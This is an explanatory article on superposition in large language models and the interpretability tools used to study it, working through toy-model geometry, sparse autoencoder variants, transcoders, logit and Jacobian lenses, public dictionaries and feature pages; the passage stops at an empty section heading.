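# Visualization and analysis tools for studying superposition in large language models

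## Superposition and the quantities a tool has to show

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents many properties of an input along overlapping directions, typically more properties than the layer has dimensions. Researchers proposed it to explain why single units of a network are so hard to interpret, and much of the software for looking inside large language models is based on this idea. The tools estimate the directions and plot them, along with how much they overlap and how often each is active. The definition of superposition determines what such a plot has to contain, and understanding that definition requires a few facts about how a language model processes text.

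A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. The numbers a layer holds for one token are its activations, and their count is the layer's width, m. Together they form an activation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with m dimensions.

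A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A more precise definition has proved difficult. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that a human can interpret, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It tentatively uses the third. The letter d stands for the number of features.

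Each feature i has a value fᵢ on each token, which is zero when the property is absent. It also has a feature direction wᵢ, a fixed vector in the activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which most of the tools assume, the activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = Σ fᵢ wᵢ, summed over all d features

Only this last step has to be linear. Whether a text is in French can depend on its words in a complicated way and still appear in the activations as more or less of one direction. The hypothesis has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points to quantities that language models represent along curves and to concepts that occupy several dimensions.

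The simplest way to read feature i back is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h extends along that direction. The result has two parts:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The first part is the signal. The second part comes from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to wᵢ, and the error it causes is called interference. A layer of width m can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

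In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define a set of features as being in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and if a single decoder can recover every feature's value from the activation vector h to within a chosen tolerance. A decoder is any rule that computes feature values from h. The score for feature i is R², which is one minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the variance of fᵢ. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

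Without the second condition, any crowded set of directions would count as superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into m dimensions grows exponentially with m, so there is plenty of room for them. But the layer holds sums of directions, and two different sums can land on the same point. Superposition can still work if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small fraction of tokens, so that few directions enter any one sum.

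### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work through, fits two features into a layer of width 1. Let f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The layer stores

h = f₁ − f₂

so the two feature directions are +1 and −1, exact opposites. If only the first feature is active, h is 1. If only the second is, h is −1. If neither is, h is 0, and if both are, h is again 0.

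Now take a decoder built on the ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is exactly right in three of the four cases. In the fourth, with both features active, it reports neither. That case has probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p², while the variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The score is

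R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 when features are active 10% of the time and 0.99 when they are active 1% of the time, and it approaches 1 as p falls towards zero.

A linear decoder predicts f₁ as a·h + c for some constants a and c. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2. This doesn't depend on the probability p, so greater sparsity doesn't help. f₁ is usually zero at h = 0 and always zero at h = −1, but a straight line that rises between h = 0 and h = 1 has to fall by the same amount between h = 0 and h = −1, where the ReLU is flat.

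Sharing the dimension also has to produce less error than storing f₁ exactly and dropping f₂, which it does when the features are rare. If the decoder always reports the dropped f₂ as zero, the total squared error is p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. If the decoder instead guesses the average of f₂, dropping it gives an error of p(1 − p), and sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3.

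A common test for whether a network represents a property is a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to detect that property from the activations. In the example, a probe never gets past one half, however cleanly the layer stores the feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low probe score need not mean the feature is absent. The gap between decoders persists at larger scale. In the results they collect, a single linear map that reads back every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of h can work with a width of order k log(d/k). A claim that a layer holds a certain number of features is therefore incomplete without the decoder and the number of features active together.

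*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit with colours. It represents three features, red, green and blue, as directions 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional plane. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point, and no decoder can distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours may be present, salmon is excluded and each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of values.

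### Polysemantic neurons

Much writing about superposition starts from neurons, which makes it easy to confuse superposition with polysemanticity. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. Such neurons are common in language models. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an early attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, fewer than one in fifty. Superposition can explain this, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

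Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to exactly one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, with an inner product of zero, and reversing the rotation recovers the original code without loss, so the layer has no superposition by the definition above.

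Real networks can get into this state for several reasons. Training may stop at a workable solution that mixes features for no benefit, or a neuron may combine two properties that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues describe work in which polysemantic neurons form because of random initialization, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The post acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of the phenomenon in a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial part of what researchers see.

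The neuron view is even weaker for the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, nothing in the architecture singles out the stream's axes. One could rotate the stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. A tool for studying superposition therefore has to show quantities that a rotation doesn't change, such as the inner products between feature directions.

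### The toy model of 2022

In 2022 it was still unclear whether trained networks use superposition. Some years earlier, work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, had suggested that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a sum of vectors for its senses. By making up the features themselves, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard produced a network in which superposition was beyond doubt.

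Their model is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The input is a list of d feature values. A matrix W with m rows and d columns compresses it to h = Wf, so that column i of W is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here b is a list of offsets, one for each feature. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the researchers assign.

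The best-known plot in "Toy Models of Superposition" draws the columns of the weight matrix W as arrows for five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the trained model represents the two most important ones as perpendicular arrows and drops the other three, much as principal component analysis would. At 80% sparsity (each feature is absent from 80% of inputs), four arrows appear in two opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, all five appear and form a pentagon.

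The loss explains the order in which shared arrangements appear. As features get rarer, inputs with exactly one active feature come to dominate the error. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The error on an absent feature j is then ReLU(⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩ + bⱼ)². If the two directions point away from each other, the inner product is negative, the ReLU cuts it to zero, and the overlap adds no error. Opposite pairs therefore appear first. A small negative bⱼ also prevents small positive overlaps from adding error. Without the ReLU, an overlap of either sign adds to the error, and Elhage and colleagues note that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

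Feature directions can be drawn as arrows only in two or three dimensions. For wider models, "Toy Models of Superposition" plots the Gram matrix WᵀW as a heatmap. Entry (i, j) is the inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ of two feature directions, so the diagonal holds squared lengths and the other entries measure overlap. The heatmap is easier to read than W because rotating the layer leaves every entry unchanged. With 20 features in 5 dimensions and no sparsity, it shows five bright cells at the top of the diagonal and nothing else. As sparsity rises, the diagonal fills up and colour appears in the off-diagonal cells.

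A companion plot condenses each row of the table into one bar. The bar's length is ‖wᵢ‖, which is near 1 for a feature the model represents and near 0 for one it dropped. Its colour shows the sum of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)² over all other features j, where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A sum of zero means feature i shares its dimension with no other feature, while a sum of 1 or more means some combination of other features can drive the reading of feature i as strongly as feature i does.

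"Toy Models of Superposition" also includes phase diagrams, which colour a grid of sparsity and importance to show what happens to one extra feature when no dimension is free for it. The feature may be dropped, share a dimension or take over another feature's dimension, and the borders between these outcomes are sharp. Shi and colleagues caution that the diagrams record the solutions that training reached and that the accompanying theory compares only a few hand-picked arrangements, so the borders are specific to that loss and data.

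### The pentagon in numbers

The five arrows at 90% sparsity are a good place to compute every one of these quantities by hand. Idealize them as five vectors of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have inner product cos 72° = 0.309, and the other pairs, 144 degrees apart, have cos 144° = −0.809. The Gram matrix is:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
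| w₂ | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| w₃ | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| w₄ | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| w₅ | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

When one feature is active with value 1, the inner products equal that feature's row of the table. For the first feature, they are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU removes the two large negative numbers but leaves false readings of 0.309 for the two neighbours. If we lengthen every arrow by a fifth, which multiplies all the entries by about 1.45, and set every offset to −0.447, the readings become 1 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. But the offset also reduces weaker signals, so a feature with value 0.5 is read as 0.28. Training settles on a compromise, which Elhage and colleagues give as the reason their pentagons sit slightly off the unit circle.

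Two features that are active together can produce the same vector as a third. If the first and third features are both active at value 1, their sum w₁ + w₃ is 0.618 times w₂. The layer then holds the same vector as when only the second feature is active, at 0.618, so the decoder outputs a feature that is absent from the input. When features are active a tenth of the time or less, these collisions are rare enough that training still produces this arrangement.

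The total overlap is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Each row has two entries whose square is 0.095 and two whose square is 0.655, which add up to 1.5, so the five rows total 7.5. Shi and colleagues set out a classical lower bound of d(d − m)/m on this total for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, so no other arrangement of five unit arrows in the plane has less total overlap.

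To say how much of the layer each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined a feature's dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)², summed over all j including i itself

The numerator measures how fully the model represents the feature, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction. In the pentagon, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five scores add up to 2, the width of the layer. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Scherlis and colleagues that the dimensionalities of all features together never exceed this width, m. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, one in an opposite pair scores 1/2, one in a triangle 2/3, and one at the corner of a tetrahedron 3/4.

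In models trained with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, a scatter plot of dimensionality against sparsity shows points clustered on horizontal lines at these fractions. The average number of dimensions per feature, m divided by the sum of all squared lengths, stays near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, which indicates that features are arranged in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this regularity and thought it was partly specific to their model.

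Later work supports this caution. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. At that size they describe the overlaps statistically rather than as particular shapes. In their approximation, the mean squared overlap is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is 0.375 for the pentagon and about 0.0009 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. A typical overlap in the larger case is 0.03, and interference is the sum of many such small terms. They also found that a narrow model leaves some features out entirely, even though all have the same statistics. Wider models represent more features, and beyond a critical width every feature has a direction. A histogram of the lengths ‖wᵢ‖ shows this change, with two peaks below the critical width and one above it.

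Prieto and colleagues instead changed the data, training an autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, so that the features are correlated as they are in real language. Many related words have clearly positive overlaps in the Gram matrix, and these overlaps help, whereas in the standard picture every off-diagonal entry is a nuisance to be kept small or negative. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which often occurs near it. The twelve months form a circle, as other researchers had seen in language models. The effect is strongest when the layer is narrow or when training penalizes large weights. A tool therefore has to show how often two features are active together as well as their overlap, because users need both to judge whether a bright cell in a heatmap is interference.

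### Known features and estimated ones

Every number in the pentagon came from W, which could be inspected directly. Elhage and colleagues had invented the features, so they knew how many there were and which column of W belonged to each. They used synthetic data because nobody has a true list of features for a real network. In a language model, a researcher can record h for as many tokens as they like, but the values fᵢ, the directions wᵢ and the count d are all unknown. Software has to estimate the directions first, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active units out of many. Every heatmap or histogram then describes those estimates.

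Small mistakes in the list of directions carry over into the plots. Suppose a method finds all of the pentagon's five directions except w₅. The formula then gives a dimensionality of 0.42 for the two neighbours of w₅ and 0.54 for the other two, when the true value is 0.40 for all five. If the method instead finds all five but lists w₁ twice, the first feature's dimensionality drops to 0.29. The layer is the same in each case, and nothing in the plot would reveal the error.

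## How software estimates feature directions in a trained model

Principal component analysis and independent component analysis return at most m directions for a layer of width m. If the layer represents more than m features, these methods can't give every feature its own direction. Most tools therefore learn a longer list of directions, called a dictionary, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Other methods take directions from labelled examples or from the model's vocabulary.

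### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run the model on a large sample of text and record the activation vector h at one layer for every token. The SAE is a small separate network that describes each h with n numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from those numbers. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

The encoder matrix E has one row eᵢ for each latent. The latent's pre-activation is the inner product ⟨eᵢ, h⟩ plus an offset bᵢ. The activation rule σ sets most pre-activations to zero, and its output zᵢ estimates a feature's value. The decoder matrix V has one column vᵢ for each latent, scaled to length 1, which estimates a feature direction. The vector c is a constant offset.

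An SAE's encoder computes feature values from h, which is what the decoder does in the definition of superposition. From here on, "encoder" and "decoder" mean the two parts of the SAE.

Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce a loss. In the original recipe, the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, summed over all n latents

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the total activity of the latents, and the constant λ sets its strength. The researcher chooses the number of latents, n, before training, so n isn't a count of the model's features. Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which Shi and colleagues estimated that about 12 million were live.

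The encoder is deliberately simple, with one matrix and one activation rule. Searching for the sparsest explanation of h could in principle recover features that this encoder misses. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who designed two of the SAE variants below, argue that the model's later layers may not be able to use a feature that takes such a search to find. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this argument.

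### One pass by hand

A small example with five latents in a two-dimensional layer illustrates the computation. The columns of V are the pentagon's five directions, each encoder row equals the matching column, and every offset is zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = w₁ and the five pre-activations are the first row of the pentagon's Gram matrix.

With ReLU as the activation rule, the first latent has an activation of 1 and its two neighbours have activations of 0.309. The decoder returns v₁ + 0.309v₂ + 0.309v₅, which equals 1.19w₁, so the squared error is 0.036. Training can remove the two false activations by lengthening the encoder rows and making the offsets negative, as in the toy model.

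The L1 penalty favours such a solution, but it also lowers the value of the latent that stays active. If only the first latent is active, the loss is (1 − z₁)² + λz₁, which is smallest at z₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE minimises its loss by outputting 0.9 for a feature whose value is 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it shifts histograms of latent values from L1-trained SAEs to the left. Gated SAEs, a 2024 variant, apply the penalty to a separate path that decides only whether a latent fires. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports that this removes the overall bias in the main settings tested, though most of the improvement in reconstruction came from better directions.

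TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token. With k = 1, it keeps the pre-activation of 1, discards both values of 0.309 and rebuilds h exactly. The researcher sets L0, the average number of active latents per token, directly by choosing k. However, a latent can be set to zero on a token because others are larger there, even if its own pre-activation hasn't changed. A fixed k also assigns the same number of latents to a full stop as to a technical term. BatchTopK instead keeps the B·k largest values across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others.

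JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θᵢ. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. With every threshold at 0.4, JumpReLU again recovers the example exactly. It also recovers a feature with value 0.5 exactly, where the toy model's ReLU with offsets gave 0.28, but it sets a feature with value 0.3 to zero. The loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values, which removes the incentive to shrink those values. A count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

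In large dictionaries, many latents also stop firing early in training and then receive no signal to improve. Gao and colleagues, who trained 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, initialized the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and also trained dead latents to predict whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. As many as 90% of latents died in their large dictionaries without such measures, compared with 7% when they were used.

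Under all of these rules, the squared-error reconstruction term gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that had 593 latents near one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations had two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. On a map of the ordinary SAE's dictionary, the 593 latents would still look like a rich cluster.

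### Encoder rows and decoder columns

Each latent has two vectors with m entries, and a plot can use either. The inner product of the encoder row eᵢ with h determines whether the latent fires, and the decoder column vᵢ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The two vectors are often identical at the start of training, but training can make them differ, because the encoder row detects more accurately when it is tilted away from directions that could activate the latent by mistake.

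Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents two features in the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6, and an SAE has learned both as decoder columns. Reading the first feature with w₁ would also pick up 0.6 of the second. The encoder row e₁ = (1, −0.75) avoids this interference because its inner product is 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂. Likewise, e₂ = (0, 1.25) reads the second feature without picking up the first. The cosine similarity between the two encoder rows (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) is −0.6, compared with +0.6 for the decoder columns, so a heatmap of encoder similarities would show the features pointing apart even though the decoder heatmap shows them pointing in similar directions.

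A plot of superposition should use the decoder columns, because they estimate the feature directions wᵢ in h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. The encoder rows are the right choice for studying what makes a latent fire. A cosine similarity well below 1 between a latent's encoder row and decoder column suggests that the encoder is compensating for overlap between feature directions.

The SAE fixes the length of each decoder column at 1, so the diagonal of the columns' Gram matrix is all ones. The strength of a feature, which the lengths ‖wᵢ‖ reflected in the toy model, appears in the latent values zᵢ instead, so a histogram of direction lengths can't show it.

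### Transcoders and Matryoshka SAEs

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it describes what a sublayer computes rather than a layer's activations at one point. The sublayer is usually the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. The transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its encoder rows lie in the input space and its decoder columns in the output space. A Gram matrix of the decoder columns shows overlap among the MLP's output directions but gives no direct information about its input directions.

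This makes it easier to connect layers. If latent i in one transcoder is active, its direct contribution through the residual stream to the pre-activation of latent j in a later one is

zᵢ ⟨vᵢ, eⱼ⟩

The inner product depends only on the weights, so software can compute it once for all inputs. The formula doesn't account for whether the total passes latent j's threshold, and it treats the attention patterns, which move information between tokens, as fixed. It also describes the transcoder rather than the MLP itself, and the transcoder may be a poor copy. Evidence on that point conflicts. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while Google, in its 2024 Gemma Scope release, found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues point out that each team may have tuned its preferred method more carefully.

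A crosscoder learns one dictionary across several layers, and each latent reads from and writes to all of them. A latent therefore has a separate decoder column for each layer, so anyone plotting its direction has to specify the layer.

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, a side effect of sparsity. Suppose one latent stands for words beginning with "s" and another for the word "snake". Representing "snake" with both requires two active latents, so training tends to build the initial letter into the "snake" latent and leave the general one inactive on that word. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct h from its first few latents alone, from longer prefixes of the list, and from the whole dictionary. The early latents must work without the later, more specialized ones, so they have to stay general.

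On a first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, but its reconstruction explained two percentage points less of the variance. In board-game models, where researchers know the true features, it did no better than the other designs. It also makes the order of the latents meaningful. If a map of a Matryoshka dictionary shows broad latents first and narrow ones later, that hierarchy comes from the training objective.

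### Directions without a trained dictionary

A researcher who can already name a property needs only some labelled examples to estimate its direction. The difference-of-means method averages h over the tokens that have the property and subtracts the average over all tokens. Makelov and colleagues used such vectors in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify who received an object. Reconstructions from these vectors preserved the model's behaviour, and edits along them changed it as expected. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although they had received less tuning.

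A plot of mean-difference vectors needs care, because they pick up correlated features. Suppose feature i is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. Substituting h = Σ fⱼwⱼ into the definition gives

(1 − p) wᵢ + Σ (average of fⱼ when i is active − overall average of fⱼ) wⱼ, summed over all j other than i

If "Christmas" usually appears near "December", the estimated vector for one contains some of the other's direction. The two estimates can then have a high cosine similarity even though the underlying feature directions are perpendicular.

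Another source of directions is the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Each row is the direction that raises one token's score. Multiplying an earlier layer's activation by the same matrix gives the logit lens, a list of the tokens that the activation already resembles. This method assumes that a concept keeps the same direction from the middle of the model to the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the method is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates between layers with a map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Such a map can learn to predict the answer before the model has computed it.

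### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a map computed from the model's own derivatives. A Jacobian is the table of these derivatives: it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one changes each number at layer ℓ slightly. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, compute it for every starting position t in a text and every position t′ from t onwards. Then they average over all these pairs and over 1,000 prompts:

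J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The result is one m × m matrix per layer. To read an activation, the software multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. W_U J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and these rows are the directions one can plot. On average, moving an activation slightly in the direction of the "spider" row makes the model more likely to output "spider", now or later, than an equally small move in any other direction.

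The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an activation's effect in one sentence. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest, its average effect is zero. The lens can therefore miss real effects that depend on context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds the largest derivatives where t and t′ coincide, and along lines at a few particular positions, so a small share of the position pairs largely determines the average J.

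The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so the lens vectors necessarily overlap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these vectors are a subset of the model's feature directions. The lens alone can't establish this, because it returns a vector for every token, even if the model has no matching feature. It also splits a concept like "prompt injection" into two words. To list the concepts in an activation h, the researchers approximate h as a sum of a few lens vectors with positive weights, normally 25 at most. This sum never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

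They ran an intervention experiment to test whether that small part matters. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they measured how far its activations extended along the lens vectors for the chosen sport and a different one, such as soccer and rugby, and swapped the two amounts. They left everything perpendicular to those two vectors unchanged. In 88% of trials, the new item entered the model's top five answers.

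They then repeated the swap with difference-of-means vectors, which don't depend on the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a sum of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. At equal strength, swapping the lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. When they also held the relevant lens coordinates fixed in later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect.

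The experiment measures the model's output, and Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens vectors for their effect on that output, so the lens part should have some advantage. The gap is still strikingly large, given how little of the variance the lens part contains. The model may also use the remainder. In other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model used a property of the text, such as its tense, to predict the next word even though the name of that property never appeared in the lens.

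These percentages come from a model whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish, so outsiders can only repeat the experiment on other models. Anthropic gave an outside researcher an advance draft and asked for a public review. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* includes a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer's team used only 25 prompts of 128 tokens and reproduced several of the findings, but one result was less clear than in Claude. In Claude's middle layers, swapping an intermediate step in a chain of reasoning had worked much better than swapping the final answer, while on some Qwen prompts the two worked about equally well. The reviewer expects the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer thinks SAEs probably capture more of the important concepts, along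 with many more unimportant ones.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a worse outcome on a much smaller model. The logit lens recovered GPT-2's own next token better at all 11 layers tested, and in the early layers the Jacobian lens ranked the correct token in the thousands. Next-token prediction is the test that most favours the logit lens, since the Jacobian lens also averages over later positions. But the result suggests checking a newly fitted lens before plotting anything with it, especially on a small model.

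Revised versions of the Jacobian lens soon followed. On 15 October 2026, *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for browsing the internals of language models, announced a "J++ Lens" and described it as a better Jacobian lens. In November, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* presented a lens that changes the averaging step. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. This can preserve effects that would cancel in one overall average. A third variant, in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, keeps the average but changes how the software computes the derivatives. Two plots labelled "Jacobian lens" may therefore use different vectors, so the label should include the version.

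### Libraries and public dictionaries

When a model already has a published dictionary, most researchers load it rather than train a new one, since training takes a lot of compute. They often use SAELens, a Python library that David Chanin and a group of volunteers maintain. Its function SAE.from_pretrained loads a dictionary, given the names of the release and the dictionary. The user then runs the language model on some text, passes the recorded activations through the encoder to get latent values, and takes the decoder columns as the directions to plot.

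Other libraries handle related tasks. Circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna maintains, uses transcoders to graph which latents contributed to an output. Anthropic's Jacobian Lens library fits new lenses and displays them. In July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* post offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The best-documented public dictionaries cover Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs and skip-transcoders for every layer and sublayer of the models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. A skip-transcoder has an extra linear path from input to output, so its latents only need to account for the rest of the output. The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers.

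For most purposes, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page recommends a smaller set of dictionaries, which cover the residual stream at four layers and have about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million latents. It suggests using the 64,000 or 256,000 size. A typical dictionary is named layer_12_width_16k_l0_small. "Width" here means the number of latents, n, not the width of the layer, m. The last part of the name indicates how many latents are active on a typical token. Neuronpedia labels the 256k size "262k" because it has 262,144 latents (256 × 1,024). One dictionary of that size covers layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model.

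Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for other recent open models. It gives their makers but not their layers or sizes, so the table includes layers and sizes only for Gemma 3.

| Model | Release | Maker | Layers and latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | every layer and sublayer; 16k to 1M latents in the recommended selection for the 4B model |
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 SAEs | David Chanin | – |
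| Qwen | Qwen Scope | Alibaba | – |
| Qwen 3.5 | Qwen 3.5 SAEs | David Chanin | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | one SAE | Goodfire | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | BatchTopK SAEs | Andy Arditi | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | one SAE | David Chanin | – |
| Olmo 3 32B | one SAE | Bartosz Cywinski | – |

A dictionary or lens is fitted to one set of weights, and many open models come in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but Neuronpedia's Gemma lens had been fitted to the base version. The paper therefore fitted a new lens using 100 passages of Wikipedia text and kept the old one only as a secondary check. The software gives no warning of such a mismatch, because both versions have the same width and every matrix multiplication still works.

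## Pages for single features and their automatic descriptions

A downloaded dictionary is a matrix with a numbered column for each latent, but it does not show what the latents respond to. To find out, researchers run text through the model, record where each latent activates and collect the results on a feature page. The page usually includes a short label written by a language model. Maps and heatmaps of the whole dictionary often use these labels to name features, so a wrong label can mislead readers of those plots too.

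### How software computes the panels

The software cuts a sample of text into prompts of equal length and computes the value zᵢ of latent i on every token.

To make the panel of strongest examples, the software sorts the tokens by zᵢ and shows the top few in context, shading each token by its zᵢ. Google DeepMind (2024) published such a panel for a latent that seems to respond to idioms, with "hot" highlighted in "hot cakes" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

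Many pages also show examples from lower activation ranges. The software divides the range between zero and the latent's maximum into bands and picks a few tokens at random from each. The bands can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of tokens. Low activations are usually much more common than high ones, so bands with equal numbers of tokens produce mostly low-activation examples.

The activation histogram counts the tokens in each narrow range of zᵢ and leaves out the zeros. Next to it is the activation density.

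The histogram and the weaker examples matter for superposition because interference tends to produce weak activations. In the pentagon dictionary with a plain ReLU, a feature with value 1 also activates the latents of its two neighbours at 0.309. If the five features occur equally often and never together, each latent fires at 1 for its own feature and at 0.309 for two others, so two thirds of the tokens that activate it are false positives. The strongest examples would all be correct, but the histogram would have a spike at 0.309 twice as tall as the one at 1.

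The panel of output tokens doesn't need any text. The software multiplies the latent's decoder column by the unembedding matrix:

s = W_U vᵢ

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the page lists the highest and lowest. Ignoring the final normalization, the latent directly adds zᵢ times that number to the token's score when it fires. This is the logit lens applied to a decoder column instead of an activation, so it also ignores any effect the direction has through later layers.

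### Two latents in Gemma 2 2B

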